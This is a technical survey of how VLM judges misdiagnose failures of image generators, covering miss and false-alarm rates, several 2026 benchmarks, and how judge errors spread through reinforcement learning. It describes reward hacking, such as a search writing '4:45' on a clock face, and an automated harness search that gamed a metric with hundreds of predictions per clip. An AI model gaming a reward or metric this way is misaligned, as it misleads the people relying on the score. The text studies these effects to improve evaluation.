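An analyser can make four kinds of mistake, and each needs its own measurement. The examples in the table are for the prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue plate".

| Mistake | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | there are four cups, and the analyser passes the image | miss rate: the share of real errors that the analyser doesn't report |
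| False alarm | the image is correct, and the analyser reports four cups | false-alarm rate: the share of correct images that the analyser flags |
| Wrong category | there are four cups, and the analyser reports a wrong position | the share of errors that get the right label |
| Wrong location | one cup has a melted handle, and the analyser draws a box around another cup | the share of reported locations that match the ones people marked |

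Many papers report only how often a judge's labels match human labels. FineGRAIN's system, for instance, matched human labels on 67% of its harder images. An agreement rate doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, and it depends on the share of test images that were faulty.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose that 10% of a generator's images are faulty. A judge catches 75% of the faulty images and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 images, the results are:

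| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Good | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 165 flags (45%) are right. The judge gives the correct verdict on 88.5% of the images, but a judge that passed every image would be correct on 90%. If the developer then asks a language model to describe what is wrong with each flagged image, more than half of the descriptions will be about errors that don't exist.

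As the generator improves, a smaller share of the judge's flags are right. If 2% of the images are faulty, then in 1,000 images the same judge catches 15 of the 20 faulty ones but also flags 98 good ones, so only 13% of its flags are right.

The measured failure rate is also too high, at 16.5% instead of 10%, but a developer can correct it. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of faulty images that the judge catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The measured rate $q$ is then

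$$q=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Here $p=(0.165-0.10)/(0.75-0.10)=0.10$. The developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from images that people have labelled, and the correction is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the unlabelled images. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't show which of the 165 flags are wrong.

### When missed errors change the ranking

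Misses do the most harm to a diagnosis when they are more common in some categories than in others. Suppose a generator makes spatial errors in 20% of its images and colour errors in 15%. A judge raises no false alarms, but it misses half of the spatial errors and a tenth of the colour errors. It reports spatial errors in 10% of the images and colour errors in 13.5%. A developer would wrongly conclude that colour is the bigger weakness and write most of the new training prompts about it.

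Dividing each category's measured rate by the share of errors that the judge catches gives the right order, since $10/0.5=20$ and $13.5/0.9=15$. This requires a separate miss rate for each category, and so enough human labels in each one. Using an average miss rate wouldn't correct the order, because both figures would be divided by the same number. Checking more images wouldn't help either, because the judge would keep missing the same share of each category. A second judge would help only if it didn't miss the same errors.

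### Damaged images that get the same score

Measuring misses requires images with known errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, made such images by deliberately damaging good ones. Their benchmark, FOCUS, contains 4,089 pairs of an original and an altered version. In 2,363 of the pairs, the two versions are images generated from a prompt. The others are text answers to questions about images. The researchers made the image pairs as follows:

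1. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a picture for each of 750 prompts from existing benchmarks, and people reviewed the results.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an instruction for adding one error, such as changing a colour or pointing a shadow towards the light. Gemini 3 Pro Image edited the picture accordingly.
3. Annotators compared the two versions. They kept a pair if the error was subtle but should clearly lower the score, and rejected it if the damage was too obvious. They put edits that shouldn't affect the score in a separate group.

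The image pairs include 1,844 with real damage, of 21 kinds, and 519 with harmless edits. The text pairs add 18 kinds of damage. The paper's total of 40 kinds evidently counts harmless edits as one.

Khan and colleagues tested four VLMs with three ways of judging. In single scoring, the VLM scores one image at a time, and a miss means the damaged image got the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, the VLM sees both images and chooses the better one, and a miss means it didn't choose the original. In reference-guided scoring, the VLM scores the damaged image with the original beside it as an example of a correct answer, and a miss means the damaged image got a perfect score. The researchers also tried versions of the first two methods in which the VLM assessed separate aspects, such as how well the image follows the prompt and whether it has visual defects. The table gives the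 miss rates for damaged images in per cent.

| Way of judging | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, overall | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Single, separate aspects | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| With a reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| Pairwise, overall | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise, separate aspects | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |

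When asked for an overall score, three of the four VLMs missed more than half of the damage. Giving them a general description of what each score means made little difference. The same VLMs did better on the text answers, missing 32% to 44% of the damage when they gave an overall score and 12% to 16% when they compared pairs on separate aspects.

Miss rates also varied by category, as with spatial and colour errors. Khan and colleagues group image damage into four categories. Violations of physics or common sense, such as a glass that falls and stays intact, were the hardest to detect in both single scoring and pairwise comparison. Incoherent scenes, such as a photorealistic person in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. Errors in written text were particularly hard to detect for judges that had a reference image.

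Sometimes a judge mentioned an error in its explanation but didn't penalise it. To see how often this happened, the researchers had another VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations. Counting these errors as caught lowered the miss rate only slightly, and mainly in single scoring, because the explanations didn't mention most of the missed errors either. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In single scoring of images, a medium reasoning setting worked better than a high one, and in pairwise comparison the high setting generally made results worse.

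These miss rates apply to subtle errors, because the annotators had removed the obvious ones. A judge would presumably miss a smaller share of a weak generator's errors. Gemini models created both the images and the damage, which may have helped Gemini as a judge.

### What pairwise comparison can fix

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison by separate aspects, which had the lowest miss rate for every VLM. This advice has limits, because scoring separate aspects also changed the scores of more images with harmless edits. In single scoring, Gemini's overall score changed for 54% of the damaged images and 45% of the images with harmless edits. When it scored separate aspects, these figures rose to 67% and 57%. The other three VLMs showed much the same pattern.

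Scoring separate aspects therefore made the judges more sensitive to any change, whether or not it mattered. Part of this effect may come from how the researchers counted missed errors. They counted an error as missed only if none of the relevant scores changed, so using more scores made a miss less likely. They also counted it as a detection when a score rose after the damage, so the true miss rates for single scoring may be higher than reported.

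Pairwise comparison has a similar weakness. The VLMs were allowed to answer that two images were equally good, but Gemini did so only 14% of the time when it compared harmless pairs on separate aspects. It usually picked a winner, even where people saw no relevant difference.

A bigger obstacle is that a developer diagnosing a generator has no undamaged original for comparison. If a prompt asks for three cups and the generator draws four in one image and five in another, a judge can pick the closer image, but that doesn't give a failure rate for counting. Pairwise comparison is better suited to ranking several images made from the same prompt, as in preference training.

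### Errors in the wrong category

The clearest test of whether VLMs can sort errors into categories uses written solutions instead of generated images. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, gave VLMs an image, a question about it, and a solution containing exactly one error. The VLM had to choose one of four types:

- a misreading of the image
- a misuse of outside knowledge, such as the wrong physical law
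- a misunderstanding of the question
- a fault in the reasoning

GPT-5 inserted the errors. Twenty experts then checked 10,000 candidate solutions in three rounds and rejected any whose error had the wrong label or could belong to more than one type. After a further quality check, 1,997 solutions remained.

The best of the 12 VLMs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, named the right error type in 66.65% of cases. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%, and random choice scored 23%. A VLM could score 44% by always answering misuse of knowledge, because 44% of the errors were of that type, so 44% is a better baseline than random choice. Three of the 12 VLMs scored below 44%, including both versions of Llama 4.

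The setup of this test revealed to the VLMs that there was an error. When Shi and colleagues added "no error" as a possible answer, Gemini's accuracy fell to 61% and GPT-5.2's fell from 64% to 59%. Every solution contained an error, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

These results are only indirect evidence about image errors. The task was harder than checking a picture of cups because it required scientific knowledge, but easier because the experts had removed all the ambiguous cases, which are common among real failures. When language models described errors in their own words, their descriptions matched human ones only about two-thirds of the time.

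Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGE*, provide direct evidence about images. They study self-correction, in which a VLM called the critic finds an error and writes an instruction, and an image editor carries it out. The critic was a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompts of the GenEval benchmark. GenEval's object detector had found errors in 1,324 of the 2,212 images. The critic responded to those as follows:

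| Critic's response to a faulty image | Share |
|---|---|
| Named the right type of error and the right object | 39.4% |
| Asked for a review instead of deciding | 34.9% |
| Passed the image | 12.4% |
| Named the wrong type of error | 10.4% |
| Named the right type but the wrong object | 2.9% |

When the critic named an error, it was right about three-quarters of the time. Some of its mistakes were systematic. For images that failed because the detector found too few objects, the critic gave the editor 84 instructions to remove objects and only 33 to add them. Anyone who added up these instructions would conclude that the generator draws too many objects, when it usually draws too few. Agarwal and colleagues note that the detector may have undercounted in some of these images.

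### Errors in the wrong place

The location of an error is harder to evaluate because people also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In videos, the analyser has to identify when an error happens. *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Spotlight, a benchmark of 600 generated clips in which people marked 1,604 errors, each with a start time, an end time and an explanation.

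An analyser's prediction has the same three parts. The evaluation compares every prediction with every human annotation. It calculates how much their time spans overlap, and a language model rates how similar their explanations are. The evaluation then pairs predictions with annotations, using each at most once, and counts a pair as a match if the average of the two scores is at least 0.7. For example, an overlap of 0.5 with a similarity of 0.9 is just enough. The final score is the same $F_1$ that SDG-Eval uses for boxes, calculated for each clip and then averaged across clips.

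Scores were low for every analyser. With a plain prompt, the small VLM Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.141. Several larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.167 and 0.200. The best result the researchers illustrate in detail came from Qwen3.5-9B with an automatically designed procedure. It found 56 of the 205 errors that people marked in 80 test clips. It made at most three predictions per clip, or 240 in total, so about three-quarters of its predictions matched no human annotation. Some of the unmatched predictions could be real errors that the annotators missed.

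### Searching for a better procedure

That procedure is called a harness, and it is a program that runs the VLM. It decides which frames the VLM sees, what questions it answers, which other vision tools to use and how to combine the results. People usually write harnesses by hand. Yadav and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, write and improve them, in a method called Harness Search and Merge:

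1. The method divides 50 annotated clips at random into five sets of ten. For each set, the language model writes three harnesses.
2. Each harness runs on its ten clips. The language model compares the predictions with the human annotations and rewrites the harness, three times in all. A new version replaces the old one only if its $F_1$ is higher and it matches at least as many errors.
3. The method tests the resulting harnesses on the other clips, and the language model merges ones that find different errors. It keeps a merged harness only if it does at least as well as the better of its parents.
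4. The best harnesses are ranked by their results on 24 other clips, which the language model never sees. A second round then builds on the first.

A search tries 144 harnesses without changing the VLM. It takes about 14 hours on a graphics processor and costs $4.60 in fees for other models.

The harness that found the 56 errors first collects many candidate errors. It runs the VLM on 2.5-second stretches of the clip, with separate questions about the prompt and the laws of physics, and uses other vision tools to pick out suspicious moments. It then removes overlapping candidates and reruns the VLM on the shortest ones at a higher frame rate to narrow down their timing. Finally, it ranks the candidates by simple rules and returns the top three.

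| Procedure for Qwen3.5-9B | $F_1$, test clips | $F_1$, generator not used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Best prompt from the benchmark | 0.173 | 0.140 |
| Harness search, 50 clips | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| Harness search by Qwen3.5-9B itself, 200 clips | 0.340 | 0.321 |

The gain also appeared on a video generator that the search hadn't used. In the last row, a small model allowed to reason for longer surprisingly wrote better harnesses for itself than DeepSeek did. The procedure around a VLM can therefore matter as much as the choice of VLM, though even the best average score was well below 1.

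The result of the search also depends heavily on how success is defined. Spotlight's original score rewards matches but doesn't penalise wrong predictions. When Yadav and colleagues used it as the goal of the search, the winning harness made 1,351 predictions per clip. Its Spotlight score was 0.824, the highest of all, but only 0.2% of its predictions were right.

Every clip in the search contained an error, so even the harnesses that used $F_1$ learned to report one by default. On a second benchmark, they reported errors in 99.5% of the real videos, which had nothing wrong with them. The researchers then repeated the search with 50 generated clips of impossible events and 12 real clips, and allowed at most one prediction per clip. False alarms fell to 7.5%, while the share of impossible events that the harnesses identified fell only from 53% to 49%. Anyone who adapts an analyser should therefore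 include correct outputs among the examples.

### The critic's mistakes and the editor's

If an image is still wrong after an attempted repair, the critic may have misdiagnosed it or the editor may have failed to follow a good instruction. To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues gave the same editor correct instructions. A program writes these from GenEval's stored requirements for each prompt and the output of its detector. If the detector finds two handbags instead of four, for example, the program writes an instruction to add two more so that there are exactly four. The table compares these instructions with others on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

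| Source of the instructions | Faulty images repaired (of 1,324) | Correct images broken (of 888) | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 42.2 |
| One general instruction for all images | 246 | 63 | 49.9 |
| Untrained critic | 226 | 23 | 50.9 |
| Observations compared by a program | 301 | 64 | 52.4 |
| Trained critic | 420 | 18 | 59.4 |
| Detector's verdicts | 512 | 0 | 64.3 |

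The untrained critic's mistakes lowered the score by 13.4 points compared with using the detector's verdicts. But the editor was responsible for even more of the remaining failures, so a failed repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. Even with correct instructions, the editor left 61% of the faulty images unrepaired, and it repaired only 19% of the counting failures. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much better generator, it left 68% of the faulty ones unrepaired.

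The general instruction quoted the prompt and told the editor to make the image match it, without diagnosing any errors. It repaired slightly more images than the untrained critic did. The critic's main advantage was that it usually left correct images alone.

### Asking for observations instead of verdicts

The "observations" row gives the results of a simple remedy, in which a different VLM, Molmo, reported the objects, numbers, colours and positions it saw, and a fixed program compared them with the prompt. FineGRAIN's counting questions work similarly. The remedy repaired 75 more images than the untrained critic but broke 41 more correct ones. The overall difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

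Separate questions make it clearer what failed, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a VLM wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an image meets, and its mistakes are independent. A correct image with a rubric of ten criteria then passes all ten only $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of the time, so a rule that fails an image for one missed criterion would reject about 40% of correct images. Pass rates for individual criteria are less affected. A criterion that every image meets would have a measured pass rate of 95% instead of 100%.

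### Training a critic on a detector's labels

Training the critic was the remedy that worked best in LEDGE. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the detector's labels for 1,530 other images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, without any human annotation. They also changed the format so the critic could list several errors per image.

Before training, the critic with the new format listed exactly the right corrections for 33.3% of the faulty images and suggested edits to 22.0% of the correct ones. After training, the figures were 70.8% and 6.5%. Training Molmo on the detector's labels also helped. The trained Qwen critic also worked on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, although it was not trained on any. It raised that generator's GenEval score from 72.0 to 76.0, while the untrained critic raised it to 74.1.

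GenEval's prompts follow a few templates, so some errors are easy to guess. A rule that always gave the most common correction for each type of prompt, without using the image, was right on 49.1% of the faulty images. The untrained critic did worse than this rule. The trained critic did much better than the rule on positions (84% against 44%) but slightly worse on counting (73% against 76%) and on simple colour prompts (51% against 60%). The rule is useless in practice because it would edit every correct image, but it shows that high accuracy on faulty images alone doesn't prove that a critic is using the image.

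A larger concern is that the same detector supplied the labels and the final scores, so the critic can learn the detector's mistakes and then score well for repeating them. One person, who didn't know which method had produced each image, checked 40 repairs from each source and confirmed 80% of the untrained critic's, 60% of the trained critic's, and 70% of those based on the detector's verdicts. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the totals accordingly, the trained critic's lead over the untrained one fell from 9.0% of all images to 3.4%. The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the measured improvement came from images that passed the detector without being repaired. Automatic judges that had no part in the training still ranked the trained critic well above the untrained one.

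Labels of this kind exist only for errors that a detector can check, which in GenEval means objects, numbers, colours and positions. A critic can't learn from them to notice a shadow that points towards the light, an error in the category that the judges in FOCUS found hardest.

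## What happens when a generator is trained on a wrong diagnosis?

When a judge's score steers a generator, the judge's mistakes affect the images as well as the statistics about them. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) asked a generator for "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45". They used a VLM's answer to the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" as the reward. A search for an image with a high reward found one with "4:45" written on the clock face, although the hands did not show that time. This is reward hacking, because the reward rose without the clock becoming correct.

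The search runs while the generator is turning noise into an image. At each step it predicts the finished image, has the VLM score the prediction, and adjusts the unfinished image in the direction that raises the score. From time to time it also discards the lowest-scoring candidates. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the VLM's raw scores for the two answers. Anything that makes "yes" more likely raises $r$, whether or not it moves the hands. The search doesn't change the generator, so the error ends with that image. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring images, but it changes the generator, so the same error could appear in later images too.

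Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a longer question that explicitly ruled out the known tricks. This worked when there were few tricks to exclude, but with four or more conditions the search tended to get stuck on poor images. The second was to ask several simple questions and add up the scores. For the clock, they asked whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12. They found the separate questions more robust, though slower because the VLM must answer each one. They give no success rates for either remedy. The clock questions would also accept an hour hand just past the 4, although at 4:45 it should be close to the 5.

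### How an unseen error spreads

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, restates a known result about where such training would end up if it ran to its optimum:

$$p^*(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of image $x$, $p^*(x)$ is its probability after training, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training multiplies the probability of any passing image relative to any failing one by $e^{1/\beta}$. The reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so training treats correct and faulty images the same if both pass.

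Suppose $e^{1/\beta}=10$ and the prompt is "three red cups to the left of a blue plate". The judge miscounts overlapping cups and has no criterion for deformed objects.

| Image | Judge's verdict | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cups apart | pass | 10% | 18% |
| Correct, cups overlapping | fail (false alarm) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong number of cups | fail | 40% | 7% |
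| Right number, but a melted handle | pass (missed error) | 40% | 73% |

The judge's pass rate rises from 50% to 91%, but the true share of correct images is still 20%. Training has nearly eliminated wrong counts, but melted handles have replaced them. The false alarms have also made correct pictures with overlapping cups rare, so the generator now draws a narrower range of correct images.

The damage comes from mistakes by the judge that follow a pattern. If it failed a random tenth of correct images and passed a random tenth of faulty ones, training would still favour correct images, but less strongly. Real training departs from the formula. In Bhatnagar's experiments, the odds of a correct image rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts.

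A wrong diagnosis does less harm if it only misdirects the choice of training prompts. Hundreds of unnecessary prompts about blue plates would waste training time, but they need not teach the generator anything false if the reward is accurate. APT lacks this protection because it uses the same VLM for both the diagnosis and the reward.

### Which defects appear under which reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro with four rewards. These were HPS, a preference score; Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check for the requested objects; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

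Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training on HPS raised the scores for looks but lowered those for following the prompt, while training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. With HPS, most scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. HPS also led to vivid, over-saturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Combining HPS with the detector gave more balanced scores, but the colours were still unrealistic.

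Deformed objects appeared under all four rewards. The examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one defective and one defect-free image for the same prompt.

| Reward | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher |
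|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than guessing. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, since a badly bent racket can still be recognisable as a racket. Training on their scores would therefore usually not favour the image without the defect.

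The last row is ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It prompts a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic defects, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 example images. The initial question was only whether the image had unrealistic-looking artifacts. One improved version names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

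The table below gives GPT-4o's realism ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. Before training, the 1B model scored 0.36 and the 7B model scored 0.55.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
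| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism ratings in every case. It also lowered the ratings for looks when HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less vivid.

The ratings show less clearly whether the original rewards made defects more common. The small generator became more realistic under all four rewards, and the large one became less realistic only under HPS and the detector. The evidence that deformities increased is mainly example images, with no count of deformities before and after training. The results do show that ordinary rewards failed to remove deformities.

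ArtifactReward could itself be open to reward hacking, since it preferred the defective image in 39 of the 202 pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are more convincing because it is a different model from the VLM that gave the reward, but the two may miss some of the same defects.

### When two VLMs make the same mistakes

Bhatnagar's study shows how much such shared mistakes can matter. It compares reinforcement learning with best-of-N, a simpler way to get better images in which the original generator makes several images and a second model picks one. The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reinforcement learning version was trained using GenEval's object detector, so the study's VLMs affected selection and evaluation but not training.

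For each of 398 prompts, the original generator made 16 images and the trained generator made one. A VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, scored each of the 16 by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt, and the highest-scoring image was selected. People then judged the selected image and the trained generator's image without knowing which generator had made each one. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a program based on another object detector, OWLv2, also judged both images.

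| Judge | Best of 16, correct | One image from the trained generator, correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |

People found the trained generator better, and a second check with newly drawn images gave a similar difference of 6.5 points. There was no difference with the VLM judge, and the difference with the detector judge was about twice as large as with people. After a correction for the number of tests in the study, only the VLM's disagreement with people remained statistically significant.

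The VLM judge passed 95% of the correct images from each source, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong picks, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained generator. A VLM had already chosen the picks over other candidates, so the wrong ones tended to contain errors that VLMs overlook.

If all 16 images for a prompt are wrong and the picker mistakes 5% of wrong images for correct ones, the chance that it mistakes at least one of the 16 is $1-0.95^{16}\approx56\%$, and it will then probably choose that image. Reinforcement learning selects among far more images during training. A judge's error rate on ordinary images, such as the miss rates measured on FOCUS, may therefore understate its error rate on images that training has selected. The formula for correcting a measured failure rate is also invalid if it uses error rates measured on images made before training.

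A different or larger judge didn't solve the problem. Bhatnagar tried two more VLMs, one from another model family and one four times as large, and both also passed the wrong picks. A larger picker, with 38 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, seemed to help. In the second human check, it reduced the gap from 6.5 points to 2.3, though part of that may be chance.

The detector judge had the opposite bias. It passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which used the same colour classifier as the training reward. Replacing that classifier with one trained elsewhere didn't remove the bias, so a detector that had no part in the training can still favour a generator trained on a similar detector.

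Training on an imperfect detector produced real improvements. On prompts that specified a position, people judged 92% of the trained generator's images correct. When they looked through up to eight images from the original generator, they found a correct one for only 52% of those prompts. On the other prompts, about three images from the original generator matched one from the trained generator. People looked at the original generator's images in sequence, which may have made them more lenient, but the other human checks also showed a large advantage for the trained generator on position.

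These human checks are also limited, because most images received only one label and two researchers supplied nearly all the labels. The two researchers agreed on 98 of 100 images from the first check that both had labelled.

### Why a list of failures collects wrong labels

Best-of-N selects images that a judge scores highly, including some it misjudges. Collecting failures has the reverse problem, because it selects outputs that a judge or an answer key rejects, including some that are correct. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM. The results are indirect evidence about image generators, but the selection works the same way.

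Researchers generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from existing descriptions of photographs. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, and have opposite answers. According to the stored labels, the VLM got at least one answer wrong in 22% of the pairs. One of the researchers then checked 100 of these failures by hand. The VLM was clearly wrong in 45, the stored label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous.

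The wrong labels accumulate because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever its label is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong and a VLM answers 90% of the questions correctly:

| | Questions | Answered correctly | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Label wrong | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Questions with wrong labels make up 5% of the total but account for 45 of the 140 failures, or 32%. This share rises as the model improves, as it does with a judge's false alarms.

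Qi and Wang filtered the failures with three other models, which answered each question from the photograph without seeing the stored label. They kept a pair only if at least two of the three models agreed with the stored label on both questions. The filter kept about a third of the failures. On the 100 failures checked by hand, it removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also removed a third of the VLM's real mistakes. Qi and Wang had tuned the filter on those 100 failures, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

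### Repaired failures and new ones

Qi and Wang then trained the VLM on 12,000 filtered pairs, mixed with an equal number of general examples to stop it from forgetting other skills. For comparison, they trained it on unfiltered failures with the same general examples, and on the general examples alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

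| Test | Before training | Filtered failures | Unfiltered failures | General examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New failures of the original VLM | 10.0 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 9.9 |
| Ordinary pairs, all types | 87.4 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Ordinary pairs, spatial relations | 66.7 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary pairs, negation | 88.7 | 79.7 | 37.8 | 83.3 |
| Choosing between two images | 74.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 48.4 |

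The first row tests the VLM only on failures. It leaves out the questions that the VLM already answered correctly, so it can't show what training has broken, even though it is the obvious measure of success and both kinds of failure data produce excellent results on it. The failures also had similar wording. A simple classifier that read the questions without the photographs got both answers right for 73% of the failure pairs.

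The ordinary pairs include questions that the VLM had answered correctly, and a person labelled them without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. On these pairs, training on filtered failures improved the VLM by 5 points, all of it from spatial relations. Training on unfiltered failures made it worse overall.

Most of that harm was on negation questions. When the question was about an object that wasn't in the photograph, such as "In the image, is there no toaster to the left of a knife?", accuracy fell from 88% to 4% after training on unfiltered failures. The VLM had learned to answer from the wording of the question instead of from the image. After training on filtered failures, accuracy still fell to 66%. Questions about absent objects made up only 6% of the negation questions in the filtered training data, and the VLM applied what it had learned about present objects to absent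 ones. None of the five established benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development revealed the problem. On each of them, the VLMs trained on filtered and unfiltered failures scored within 0.7 points of each other.

The last row shows a side effect on a task the training didn't target, choosing which of two images matches a caption. After training, the VLM often chose the same image for opposite captions. Training on the general examples alone lowered the score just as much, so the failures didn't cause the drop. Asking the VLM to describe both images before choosing recovered 10.7 points on average.

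Selecting failures may also have mattered less than the first row suggests. In a single run, Qi and Wang replaced the failures with randomly chosen filtered pairs, whether or not the VLM had failed on them. This repaired fewer of the new failures (73.4%) but gave almost the same accuracy on ordinary pairs (92.0%).

### Which checks APT's evaluation met

These studies support three checks on any generator trained with an AI judge. The first is to evaluate the images with a different kind of judge from the one that gave the reward. APT did this in part, because one of its benchmarks, GenEval, uses an object detector instead of a VLM. But GenEval covers only six simple tasks, so it can't confirm gains on other skills, and an error that both a VLM and a detector miss, such as a melted handle, would still pass.

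The second check is for people to inspect a sample of images, including ones the judge scored highly, because those are most likely to contain errors the judge missed. The sample should mix images from before and after training in random order, without labels showing which are which. APT's advantage over the handcrafted prompts was measured with automatic benchmarks, so it hasn't passed this check.

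The third is to test abilities that the training didn't target, along with examples that the generator already got right. APT's evaluation did this only partly. Its benchmark prompts were new, but they mostly tested skills that its rubrics rewarded. The main exception was the diversity score, which showed the loss of variety. Because the rubrics leave out visual defects, the most useful test to add would be a comparison of hands, faces and object shapes before and after training.

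## How many failure modes does the analysis miss?

Nobody has a complete list of a generator's failure modes, so developers can only estimate coverage, the share of failure modes that an analysis finds. An analysis can miss a failure mode at four points. The table shows how, at each point, it could miss that a generator draws every clock at ten past ten.

| What limits the analysis | How it hides the clock failure | Remedy |
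|---|---|---|
| The prompts available | no prompt asks for a clock showing a particular time | more varied prompts |
| The number of samples | such prompts exist, but the test doesn't draw any | more samples |
| What the judge can see | the judge can't read the hands and passes the images | a better judge, or people |
| The categories | the failures go under "wrong attribute" with hundreds of others | finer or open-ended categories |

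More computing reliably solves only the shortage of samples. Running the same analysis for ten times as long draws ten times as many prompts from the same set, but the judge and the categories stay the same. A judge that can't read clock hands still can't read them after ten times as many images. Some systems, such as FailureAtlas and ProbeLLM, use computing to write new prompts, but FailureAtlas is limited to its vocabulary, and ProbeLLM depends on the topics that its language model suggests.

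### Labels and the failures behind them

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that discussions of language models' errors often confuse. A failure event is one wrong output. A taxonomy category is a label that researchers chose. A latent failure mode is the underlying pattern that the label should capture, and nobody can observe it directly. In the clock example, each wrong clock is an event, "wrong attribute" is the category, and the tendency to draw the hands at ten past ten is the failure mode.

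Finding examples of every label doesn't show that an analysis has found every failure mode. SDG has only two types of defect, misalignment and artifact, which together cover everything an annotator might mark. After a few dozen images, a developer would probably have examples of both but might have found very few of the failure modes.

Several categories can also share a cause. In an example from Arbuzov and colleagues, letting a language model run Python code removes calculation errors from categories as different as arithmetic, unit conversion and counting.

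Better evidence would come from a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct modes found against the number of failures examined. If the curve flattens, the test probably has few modes left to reveal. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody has published such a curve for any taxonomy of language-model errors, or measured how closely the labels match the underlying modes. They assume that after $T$ failures the number of modes found is at most

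$$C(T)=A+\sigma\ln T,$$

and they set $\sigma$ at about 1.85. That value comes from single totals, such as 17 categories from roughly 10,000 failures ($17/\ln 10{,}000\approx1.85$, with $A=0$).

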